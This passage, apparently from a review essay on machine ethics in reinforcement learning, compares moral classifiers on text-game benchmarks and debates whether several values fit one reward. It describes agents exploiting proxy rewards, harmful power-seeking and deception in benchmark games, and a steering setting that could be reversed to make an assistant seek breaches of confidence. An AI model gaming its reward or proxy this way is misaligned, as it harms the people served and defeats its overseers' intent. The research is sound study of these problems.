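| Perfect labels alter the action scores | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Altering the scores with the classifier cut immorality by 39%, lowering it in 22 of the 25 games, with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, but its tables give the smaller numbers.) Using the games' own labels instead of the classifier cut immorality by 96%. The method of altering the scores therefore worked well, and most of the remaining wrongdoing came from the classifier's mistakes.

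The absence of a trade-off is less impressive than it looks, because none of these agents made much progress. An agent that earns under 4% of the available points has rarely reached the puzzles where stealing advances the game. The human experts finished every game with 0.14 immorality per percentage point of progress, compared with 0.52 for the agent with the classifier.

Pan and colleagues' MACHIAVELLI (2023) is a harder test of the trade-off. It has 134 text games in which the player chooses actions from a menu. It includes labels for wrongs such as deception and killing, for power-seeking and for harm to other characters' well-being. *AI Deception* (2023), summarising the original findings, reports that reinforcement-learning agents without ethical guardrails achieved the most but behaved the worst, and that GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between its goals and ethical behaviour.

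Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran ten of the games, chosen because they cover the most kinds of wrong. They tested Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience, which lowers the scores of harmful actions during training much as in Jiminy Cricket. They also tested a method of their own, which leaves a trained agent as it is and mixes a classifier's preferences into its choices:

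π(action) = (1 − α) × P_task(action) + α × P_moral(action)

P_task is the chance that the trained agent would pick the action, P_moral is the chance based on the classifier, and α is the classifier's share of control. In the table, violations, power and harm are scaled so that a random player scores 100 on each.

| Agent in MACHIAVELLI | Points | Violations | Power | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
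| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Classifier mixed in, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Classifier in full control, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| True labels, minimising violations | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 66 |

The conscience did very well here, keeping 93% of the reward-only agent's points while removing about nine tenths of the violations that agent committed beyond the random player's level. Mujtaba and colleagues argue that their method gives better alignment, and it does produce slightly fewer violations. But their agent lost almost half its points with α at 0.5, and it scored no better than the random player when the classifier had full control.

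The mixing formula accounts for some of this. A softmax turns the home-care assistant's task scores of 8, 5 and 3 into a 95% chance of telling the daughter. If the classifier's side gives that action 5% and α is 0.5, the assistant tells her half the time. An agent whose task scores strongly favour a harmful act will still do it often unless the classifier has nearly all the weight, and at that point the agent no longer pursues its task.

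With the classifier in full control, an agent steered away from killing killed half as often as a random player, and one steered away from deception deceived about 65% as often. But the overall figure of 95, an average over agents that were each steered away from one wrong, is barely below random. A component built around a single value, such as not killing, evidently does little to prevent other wrongs, such as stealing.

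### Putting the same information into the reward

All these agents had moral information that the reward-only agent lacked, so their better behaviour does not show that the component had to be separate. Jiminy Cricket includes a closer comparison, in which the classifier lowered the reward by 0.5 whenever it flagged an action, and the agent learned from that single, adjusted number. Immorality fell to 2.15 with this method, compared with 1.90 when the classifier altered the action scores. With perfect labels the gap was far larger, at 1.26 for the adjusted reward and 0.13 for the altered action scores.

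That favours the separate component, but the two penalties differed greatly in strength. A large enough gain can outweigh a 0.5 deduction from the reward, while lowering an action's score by 10 effectively bans that action. A larger deduction from the reward might have closed much of the gap.

The newer benchmark, *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It consists of 98 small grid worlds based on variations of the trolley problem. In one, a trolley heads for five people while the agent tries to reach a green square. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that three other people die, or push one bystander onto the track. The designers rank the relevant norms in a "morality chain" and score the agent on how well it follows the ranking.

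The score is a weighted average, with weights set so that a lower norm can rarely outweigh a higher one. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher weight is found by adding 1 to the sum of the weights below it, then dividing the result by the smallest difference in compliance that the designers care about. If that difference is 0.01, the three lowest norms have weights of 1, 200 and 20,200. The trolley example has two norms. One forbids harming someone by a push, and the other requires as few deaths as possible, measured as a share of five. The three choices score as follows.

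| Norm ranked first | Push one person | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm by pushing | 0.004 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Fewest deaths | 0.796 | 0.403 | 0.005 |

Rosen and colleagues trained one agent with PPO, a standard algorithm, on the task reward alone, which is 100 for reaching the goal minus 1 per step. They trained a second PPO agent on a single combined reward, the task reward minus a weighted moral cost. They also used two methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that keep the moral cost separate and are designed to maximize task reward while holding that cost under a limit.

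The agent with a single combined reward scored highest in all 14 pairings of a morality chain with a scenario, averaging 0.91. The two methods designed to respect a separate constraint, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, averaged 0.74 and 0.25, and PPO on the task reward alone averaged 0.23. Acting at random averaged 0.45 and beat PPO-Lagrangian in 13 of the 14 pairings.

This doesn't establish that one reward is better. The combined reward uses the same norm weights as the final score, so the agent trained on it was optimising nearly the same measure it was tested on. That can't fully explain its advantage, because the constrained methods could learn from the same moral cost. Another likely reason is that a fixed limit on moral cost works badly in dilemmas. If fewest deaths ranks first, pushing has a cost of about 0.20, flipping the switch 0.60 and doing nothing 1.00. A limit of 0.1 rules out every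 option, while a limit of 0.7 allows three deaths when one was possible. Subtracting the cost from the reward still favours the least bad option.

Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail when norms conflict. That seems right, but their main results include moral scores and not task rewards, so they don't show how much reward the winning agent gave up. The researchers also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a tragic dilemma between norms of equal force.

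Together, the two benchmarks suggest that the quality of an agent's moral information and the weight given to it matter more than whether that information is part of the reward or in a separate component. A proper test would give both designs the same moral labels, try each design with several weights on those labels, and then test both on new games.

### Components that deal in reasons

The ethics module in Dargasz's package-delivering robot bases its verdicts on reasons, whereas a classifier's score of 0.9 gives none. The module uses default rules, which hold unless a higher-priority rule defeats them. It blocks certain moves to protect people on the bridge and switches the robot to rescuing people in the water. This combination is sensible because forbidding moves would not by itself make the robot rescue anyone.

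The robot learns these rules from corrected cases. If it drives past a drowning person, a moral judge (in practice perhaps a group of people with a stake in the system) tells it that there was a reason to help, and it adds the missing rule. It can learn priorities the same way. Unlike a change to a classifier's weights, a correction to the rules applies wherever the same fact turns up, and an inspector can read it.

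Dargasz reports that a prototype learned its obligations from feedback and acted on them, and that it looked promising in a comparison with a popular multi-objective method. But the judge in these tests was a rule-based program, so they show that the prototype can recover rules somebody has already written down, which is easier than learning from people who disagree.

The design also leaves the hardest moral question, which duty takes priority, to the judge. Dargasz accepts that a robot that ranks rescuing people above not pushing them could justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would find that appalling. Dargasz replies that the architecture does not presuppose a correct ethical theory, which is true, but somebody still has to choose the priorities. The thesis also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A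 default rule triggered by a person in the water applies equally whether the rescue has a 90% or a 1% chance of success.

*Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, summarises a system in which several moral components produce the reward. Learning agents share out energy in a simulated electricity grid, and separate judges assess each action against different moral values. The judges apply logical rules in one version, while in the other each value has a graph of arguments for and against the action, and arguments can defeat one another. The system converts the verdicts into a numerical reward for the agents to learn from. A designer who finds an agent exploiting a loophole can close it by adding an argument, which is simpler than rewriting a formula.

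The agents learned from these verdicts, but the logical version gave weaker results. Chaput suspects that its rules were too simple to give the agents enough information. Combining the verdicts into one reward also hides conflicts between the judges, so he later built a version that keeps the values separate and checks for dilemmas.

In the home-care example, this version works roughly as follows. Suppose telling the daughter achieves 0.2 of the attainable level for confidentiality and 0.9 for her mother's welfare, silence achieves 0.9 and 0.3, and asking the patient achieves 0.8 and 0.7. The system first discards any action that another one beats on every value. It then checks the remaining actions against minimum levels that the user has set, say 0.6 for each value. Asking the patient meets both minimums, so there is no dilemma. If the patient is unconscious, telling fails on confidentiality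 and silence fails on welfare, so the system asks a human to choose. It stores that person's choice and repeats it in situations the person has marked as similar.

The choice does not use fixed relative weights for confidentiality and welfare. Chaput counts this as an advantage, because people find numerical weights hard to state and may doubt that such values are comparable at all. But the moral judgement still depends heavily on the thresholds. If a user lowers the welfare minimum to 0.25, silence becomes acceptable and the system no longer reports a dilemma. Chaput regards this dependence on the user as a strength, and presents the work as a proof of concept in a simulation whose rules he wrote.

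None of these projects tested whether several ethical theories guide a machine better than one, though Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) planned to in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*. Their robot would play board games with children and might lose on purpose. It would also train older adults to sort pills and might give them false encouragement. The researchers intended to record human decisions as a baseline, evaluate each ethical framework alone, and then compare them with an integrated system in which moral emotions such as empathy selected the framework.

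The project built the parts of the system, but the promised comparison does not seem to have been published. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues drew cases from surveys of 100 laypeople and 22 ethics experts. The robot finds the surveyed case most like its situation and copies people's responses to it in proportion to their frequency. But it used one framework that the researchers had chosen in advance, and they had not yet added moral emotions or run trials with people. A later abstract by Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues, *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, covers the surveys and the architecture and adds ChatGPT as another source of moral opinion.

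### Missed wrongs, slow harms and lost points

A moral component is only as good as its ability to recognize wrongs. The classifier in Jiminy Cricket was right 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and caught 89.6% of the wrongs they were meant to find. When most actions are harmless, even a classifier this accurate can flag more harmless actions than wrong ones. For example, if 100 of 1,000 possible actions are wrong, a classifier that catches 90% of them and flags 11% of the harmless ones will flag 90 wrong actions and 99 harmless ones.

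The ten it misses may also do disproportionate damage, because the agent takes the highest-scoring action left rather than choosing at random. If ten harmful acts would all please the daughter greatly and the classifier catches nine, the assistant is likely to choose the tenth. A second classifier would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that better moral models will improve behaviour, and their result with perfect labels supports this. Mujtaba and colleagues prioritised catching wrongs over avoiding false alarms, because a missed wrong can lead to a violation. That is reasonable in a game about murder and theft, but for the home-care assistant, wrongly flagging the act of asking the patient could rule out the best available action.

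Harms that build up slowly are harder to catch. The Jiminy Cricket classifier scores one command at a time. Suppose the assistant mentions a hospital appointment to the daughter on Monday, a new prescription on Wednesday and the name of the ward on Friday. Each remark might score 0.2, well under the threshold, but together they tell her the diagnosis. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a penalty in the reward has an advantage here, because it can take account of what an action led to, and they suggest combining the two methods. Chaput argues that a designer need only judge the present step, because the learning agent already adds up future rewards. That works if some later step is judged bad, but if every step passes, the total won't reflect the harm.

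MoralityGym partly deals with accumulation by counting the total number of people harmed in an episode. But its rules about particular acts penalize only the first violation in an episode, so they don't discourage an agent from repeating that violation.

The artificial conscience in MACHIAVELLI lowered the agent's score by only about 7%. Mujtaba and colleagues' method loses more points, but they argue that it needs no retraining and lets people choose the balance for each value. However, a single setting determines whether their classifier steers the agent away from a kind of act or towards it, and they show that this setting can undo restraint that an agent learned in training. Anyone who can change it in the home-care assistant could make the assistant seek out chances to breach the patient's confidence.

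## Can several values be folded into a single reward?

The benchmark results do not settle whether moral information should be part of an agent's reward, and they rest on the assumption that it can be. Whether one number can combine several values depends on what the number is for. A single reward can make almost any one way of behaving score highest, but it usually cannot reproduce a person's ranking of all the alternatives if that ranking depends on a limit, a strict priority, or concern for whichever value is least satisfied.

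### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), the DeepMind researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. Their reward is a single number, which they wrote can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They treated learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

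Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes every available resource. They also reversed the argument about generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, while the reverse is false. That is correct, but an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for combining them to choose an action.

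Vamplew and colleagues cite evidence from biology that animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and much else, and that no single signal in the brain seems to add them all up. But evolution produced those animals by selecting for reproductive success alone. They accept that an agent trained on one reward could likewise, in theory, develop several internal rewards, but they think it more practical to design the objectives than to wait for them to emerge.

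Sutton had earlier made a different claim, the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of one reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two claims, and the reward hypothesis matters more for moral judgement. An agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles might become extremely intelligent, but that would not show that respect for a patient's confidence can be written as a reward.

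### A compromise that no weighting selects

Scalarisation turns a vector reward, with its separate number for each objective, into a single number, most simply by a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Suppose the home-care assistant's three options have the scores below for the patient's welfare and her confidentiality. Asking first scores only 4 on welfare, because it tires the patient and delays the help, and only 4 on confidentiality, because the daughter is in the next room and will guess that there is something to know.

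| Option | Welfare | Confidentiality | Sum, 0.2 on welfare | Sum, 0.5 on welfare | Sum, 0.8 on welfare | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask first | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If welfare has weight w and confidentiality has weight 1 − w, telling is worth 10w, silence is worth 10(1 − w), and asking is worth 4 at any weighting. Either telling or silence is always worth at least 5, so asking is never the best option. Negative weights could select it, but they would treat welfare and confidentiality as bad. A rule that compares the options by the lower of their two scores selects asking.

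In general, as Vamplew and colleagues explain, no weighted sum will favour a compromise that falls short of the straight line between two more extreme options. Many compromises do not fall short of that line. If asking scored 6 on both values, for example, any weight on welfare between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Equal weights would also have selected the compromise in the earlier illustration of Chaput's system.

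A defender of the weighted sum can also point to a fourth option, in which the assistant tosses a coin, telling the daughter on heads and staying silent on tails. That averages 5 for welfare and 5 for confidentiality, which beats asking on both. If only averages matter, asking should be rejected, as it was under the weighted sum. Even the rule about the lower score, applied to average scores, ranks the coin toss above asking.

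The coin still seems a terrible way to treat the patient. On every toss, the assistant either breaks her confidence or leaves her daughter unable to help, and a good average doesn't help the patient. Asking scores higher than the coin only under a rule that requires each outcome to be acceptable in itself. Such a rule takes the lower of each outcome's two scores before averaging, so the coin is worth 0 and asking is worth 4.

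That rule also produces one number. A designer could give asking a reward of 4 and the alternatives 0, and an ordinary learning agent would ask. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. So the home-care case counts against adding these two scores, but some other single reward might still work.

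### Why coherent evaluators add up

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes the weighted sum hard to avoid. He was combining people's preferences, but the theorem can also be applied to scoring modules in a machine. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states it for learning agents. The theorem has two main assumptions.

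The evaluators and the combined ranking must each be coherent in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory. That means four things:

- Completeness: it ranks any two prospects, or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 50% chance of A is better than a 50% chance of B, provided the other 50% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
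- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The other assumption, called Pareto indifference, is that if every evaluator ranks two prospects equal, the combined ranking does too. It follows that the combined value V of any prospect p is

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + … + wₖVₖ(p)

where V₁ to Vₖ are the evaluators' own values and c is a constant.

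The home-care case shows roughly why. Pareto indifference means that the combined value depends only on the evaluators' scores, so it can be written as f(welfare, confidentiality). The coin toss between telling and silence scores (5, 5). Because the combined ranking is coherent, f(5, 5) must be halfway between f(10, 0) and f(0, 10). The same holds for every gamble between any two options, so f can never curve, which makes it a weighted sum of the two scores plus a constant.

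The rule that takes the lower score of each outcome therefore has to break one of the assumptions. Compare the coin toss with an option that is certain to score 5 on both values. The two are equal on welfare and on confidentiality, but the rule gives the certain option 5 and the toss 0, which breaks Pareto indifference. Taking the lower of the two average scores breaks independence instead. Telling and silence tie at 0 under that rule, so independence requires a coin toss between them to score 0 as well, but it scores 5.

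Someone who prefers the certain option thinks the two evaluators' separate averages leave something out. A supporter of Harsanyi can accept this and still keep Pareto indifference by adding a third evaluator, which scores whether a single outcome respects both values. If asking scores 10 on that measure and the others score 0, a plain sum gives telling 10, silence 10 and asking 18. This preserves the theorem, but the new evaluator contains the old combination rule under another name. If designers can add an evaluator whenever they dislike a verdict, the theorem barely limits the verdicts.

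There is also reason to doubt the scores. The theorem applies only if they measure how each evaluator values gambles, so a welfare score of 4 has to mean that, for her welfare, asking is exactly as good as a 40% chance of telling and a 60% chance of silence. Questionnaire ratings don't measure this. If the right scale were the square root of those ratings, telling would score about 3.2 and 0, and asking 2 and 2. With equal weights, asking would then score 2 overall and telling about 1.6. Many people who feel sure that the assistant should ask would probably reject the original 4s once they understood what those scores meant.

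Pitis points out that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that all the evaluators use the same probabilities. If the confidentiality module assigns a 60% chance to the daughter telling the neighbours and the welfare module assigns 5%, the theorem fails. A designer can restore it by giving both modules the assistant's probabilities, which is reasonable if the assistant has better information than either module. The theorem also does not determine the weights, which are even harder to choose if the evaluators are rival ethical theories with no common scale.

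### Refusing to add

Critics of the weighted sum mostly reject one of the coherence conditions, and Bowling and colleagues are helpful on what each rejection costs.

Dropping completeness allows values to be incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If telling and silence were equally good, a slightly warmer conversation with the daughter would make telling better, but if they are incomparable, that small improvement leaves them incomparable. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy as an example, and mention that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness.

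That may well be true of some moral conflicts, but the assistant still has to do something, even if it only waits. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent with separate objectives should hand unfamiliar trade-offs to a responsible human. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could try to contact someone or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system needs a ranking, or a way of choosing without one, because it has to act at once and let people review the decision afterwards.

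A strict priority between values violates continuity. Suppose an assistant always puts confidentiality first and uses welfare only to break ties. If a patient collapses, calling an ambulance might carry a one-in-a-million chance that a neighbour overhears her diagnosis. The strict priority forbids the call however small that risk is, which is not what most people mean when they say that confidentiality comes first.

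A single number cannot represent strict priorities in general, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, but a large enough weight can imitate them when the list of options is finite. If confidentiality scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and welfare scores lie in the same range, a weight of 11 on confidentiality and 1 on welfare ensures that one point of confidentiality outweighs any possible difference in welfare. MoralityGym's steeply rising weights work the same way.

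With the weight at 11, however, the assistant does call the ambulance, which is a better result than strict priority gives. The call gains 10 points of welfare and carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 points of confidentiality, an expected loss of about 0.0001 after weighting. With a weight above a million, the assistant would again not call. For any finite list of options, a large enough weight reproduces the ranking that strict priority gives. But if an agent can mix its policies in any proportion, the differences in confidentiality between them can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough for all of them. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward then reproduces the whole ranking, except in trivial cases.

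Limits on a value can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues construct one example, and the home-care scores give another. Suppose the assistant must average at least 5 for confidentiality and otherwise maximises welfare. The coin toss averages 5 for both values and meets the limit, while telling the daughter for certain does not, so the toss is better. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that she never comes, which has the same result as silence. The toss then averages 2.5 for welfare and 7.5 for confidentiality, while telling her if she comes averages 5 for both. Both options meet the limit, so telling her is now better for its higher welfare. The ranking of what to do if she comes has reversed only because she might not come.

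A limit on the average lets silence in one case offset a breach in another. Applying the limit to every outcome prevents this, but then any chance of a breach is unacceptable and the ambulance problem returns.

Dargasz observes that teaching ethics through reward tends to suit consequentialism, since rewards are usually assigned to results. A designer can also assign them to acts, for example by deducting 10 points whenever the assistant discloses something without consent, whatever the consequences. But an agent that maximises its total will disclose once today if that saves it from disclosing five times next week. Someone who believes the patient has a right to confidentiality may think the assistant should refuse today, even if refusing leads to more breaches later.

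The remaining option is to let the weights depend on context. Pitis stresses that Harsanyi's theorem rules this out, since the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. Doctors seem to give confidentiality less weight when silence endangers somebody else, but their judgement may instead reflect different scores with the same weights. If silence would expose another person to serious harm and so scores −50 for welfare, equal weights give telling an overall score of 5 and silence −20.

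Vamplew and colleagues make a similar argument from the brain, where the value of food rises with hunger, as if the relative weights of the drives kept changing. But a single reward can also make food worth more to a hungry animal if it depends on the animal's state. If nothing relevant differs between two situations, changing the weights looks arbitrary. For example, an assistant that cared less about confidentiality at weekends would only teach the daughter to ask then. The remaining objection is practical, because somebody has to anticipate every fact that should change a score.

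### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. This is a much tighter restriction than having one number.

Suppose the patient says, "Tell both my children or neither." The assistant sees her daughter in the morning and her son in the afternoon, and its state records only who is in the room. Let d₁ and d₀ be the rewards for telling and not telling the daughter, and s₁ and s₀ the same for the son, with any discount already applied. The acceptable policies earn d₁ + s₁ and d₀ + s₀. The unacceptable ones, which tell only one child, earn d₁ + s₀ and d₀ + s₁. The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable totals, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

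A designer can still make "tell neither" the single best policy, but the reward cannot express that either consistent policy is fine and both inconsistent ones are worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks of this kind cannot be captured by any Markov reward. Its simplest example requires an agent on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

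They also provide an algorithm that takes a known, finite environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The random tasks were not moral ones, so these results give little indication of how often a reward would fail to express moral requirements, but they show that inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases.

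In the case of the two children, the designer can add what the daughter already knows to the state, then reward the assistant for treating her brother the same way. Bowling and colleagues show that a single reward always exists if preferences over whole histories meet the four coherence conditions. At each step, the agent's reward is the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and it may be impossible for any real machine to compute.

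One further condition is provably necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the current step. Adding the same event before two possible futures may leave the difference in their value unchanged or shrink it by a fixed factor, but must never reverse it. The patient's instruction breaks this condition because telling the son is better than not telling him if the daughter has already heard the news, but worse if she has not.

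Combining separate values can also require memory when they discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with a procrastinator. Play is worth 0.5 a day, but each day of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3 a day and keeps 90% of its value for each day of delay. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which has the lowest total of the three plans.

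An assistant that weighs the daughter's relief today against her mother's trust over several years could put off an awkward conversation in the same way. Pitis proves that if the values can have different discount rates, no step-by-step reward meets all the conditions for combining them while keeping today's plans consistent with tomorrow's choices. The problem doesn't arise if the discount rates are equal. His solution adds memory, with one extra parameter for each objective.

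Skalse and Abate set a more demanding test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones it does find. Only weighted sums pass this test because, apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward reproduces a ranking by the lowest score on any value, by strict priority among values, by the number of thresholds met, or by one value subject to a minimum on another. The test suits moral judgement, which includes judging one wrong act to be worse than another.

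Skalse and Abate obtain a similar result for caution. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and wanting every outcome for the patient to be acceptable is somewhat like that preference. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer can't generally make an agent more careful about gambles by changing its rewards without also changing how it ranks sure outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that two Markov rewards that rank every conceivable history the same way can then differ only in scale and starting point, and neither difference affects how the agent treats gambles. The limit doesn't hold in some environments where enough of those histories are impossible, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail to make use of this.

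Requirements about what the agent is able to do pose a different problem. For example, an assistant might be required always to be able to stop and consult the patient. It can meet this requirement without ever consulting her, so there may be no event to reward. A designer could list every state in a particular house where the patient is out of reach and penalise each one, but the list would be wrong for the next house. Skalse and Abate show that for any requirement of this kind a suitable reward exists in each known environment, but no single reward works in all of them unless the requirement does not really depend on the environment.

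An earlier paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, treated multi-objective, risk-averse and ability-based tasks as a disproof of Sutton's claim. Bowling and colleagues list the conditions under which the claim holds, without affirming or rejecting it. Their approach is more useful here because "one number isn't enough" can mean that the values are incomparable, that no risk of a breach is acceptable, or just that the machine needs a better memory, and only the memory problem is an engineering one.

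### What designers can write down and inspect

Proving that a suitable reward exists does not help anyone find it. Vamplew and colleagues remark that describing a squirrel as maximising a single reward for survival gives an engineer no information about how to build a machine that behaves like one. The designer who gave asking a reward of 4 already had to know that asking was right, and working that out is most of the task for a robot in an unfamiliar house.

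Separate scores leave the designer with smaller questions, such as how much a disclosure harms confidentiality, but they do not remove the problem of comparing values. Abel and colleagues quote a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A vector reward lets the designer score these two harms separately during training, but a robot that can avoid only one needs relative weights or a priority by the time it acts.

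Separate scores make it easier to change an agent's priorities. Suppose the patient says she no longer minds what her daughter knows. An agent trained only on the weighted sum cannot tell which part of it came from confidentiality, so it has to learn again from new rewards. If the agent has instead learned how its actions affect each value, it can lower the weight on confidentiality and switch policy almost at once. Vamplew and colleagues propose a routine for this in which the agent prepares good policies for many possible trade-offs, people or the system select one, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the choice.

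They also expect separate scores to give better explanations. After a complaint, an assistant with a single reward can report only that telling the daughter scored highest, while one with separate scores can report that it expected 10 for welfare and 0 for confidentiality, and that it would have stayed silent if confidentiality had carried more weight. These explanations matter because the engineers who set the original trade-off are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not bear the responsibility when the system is in use.

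These benefits hold even if Harsanyi is right. An assistant can maximise a weighted sum and still record each term, and that record may be more useful to an inspector than a more sophisticated way of combining the terms. But the record has to come from the scores that determined the decision, and a language model trained only on their total may have learned to satisfy one value by sacrificing another.

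## Do several objectives make a measure harder to exploit?

Adding objectives protects only the values that designers include. Using several evaluators of the same value helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In experiments, groups of reward models are harder to exploit than single models, but an agent can still exploit errors that the models in a group share.

### Why trying harder can make things worse

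A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what designers want. When the home-care assistant learns from the daughter's ratings, those ratings are a proxy for her mother's welfare. At first they rise because the mother's care improves: her pills arrive on time and the house is warm. Once those improvements run out, the easiest way to raise the ratings is to please the daughter. An agent searching for high scores finds both good acts and overrated ones, and the longer it searches, the more of its gains come from overrating.

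*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the pattern that Gao and colleagues found when a system generates n answers and keeps the one its reward model scores highest:

true quality = d₀ + d₁√D − d₂D

D measures how hard the system has searched and grows with the logarithm of n, and the other letters are constants. For example, with d₀ = 0, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 0.5, quality peaks at 2 when D is 4, returns to 0 when D is 16, and is negative after that. The proxy's score can keep rising throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern even in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

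### Values that nobody included

An incomplete proxy can do harm even if it is perfectly accurate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point raising one requires lowering another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0, the starting total is 16 and the system ends up as follows.

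| Attributes in the objective | Each included attribute | Each omitted attribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement and diversity | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | none omitted | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it is scored on. The robot can appear to succeed at first. In their simulation, optimising revenue and engagement initially raised the total, which then levelled off and fell below its starting value. The same eventually happened with every other pair of attributes.

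In the table, adding objectives helps, and users end up better off than they started when three of the four are included. But that result depends on well-being not being able to fall below 0. A second theorem covers worlds in which increasing any attribute eventually becomes impossible or not worth the loss in the others. In those worlds, leaving out even one attribute can do unlimited damage if that attribute can fall far enough.

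Adding confidentiality to the home-care assistant's welfare reward stops it from revealing confidences to improve care. It doesn't protect the patient's wish to do things for herself, which now competes with two measured values. The theorem assumes that every value uses up shared resources, but some omitted values probably don't. Speaking kindly to the patient, for example, uses few resources and may improve her measured welfare. The result is most worrying for values that take time or interfere with the task, as asking permission does.

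Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. First, the robot can leave unchanged everything its objective omits, though this is hard to build because the list of omitted things is long and mostly unknown. Second, people can keep revising the objective so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the margin. Revision is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their revisions. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. This favours continually correcting the objective rather than fixing a long list in advance.

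An added objective can even make a measure easier to exploit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a large reward for the end and a small one for a means to it. Suppose the assistant earns 100 when the patient decides what her family may know, after which the subject is closed for months. Because conversations lead to decisions, a designer adds 5 for each conversation about the subject. An assistant that maximises its average reward could then earn more by continuing these conversations and never letting her decide.

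### Three checks and their shared mistakes

A separate argument for having several evaluators is based on redundancy. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest an automated moral parliament, in which sub-agents representing different ethical beliefs decide together. They argue that it would be less likely to leave out an important moral consideration, which fits the omitted-values model, and that its "redundant, ensembling nature" would help make models "less gameable". They present it as a possible research goal and report no experiment testing it.

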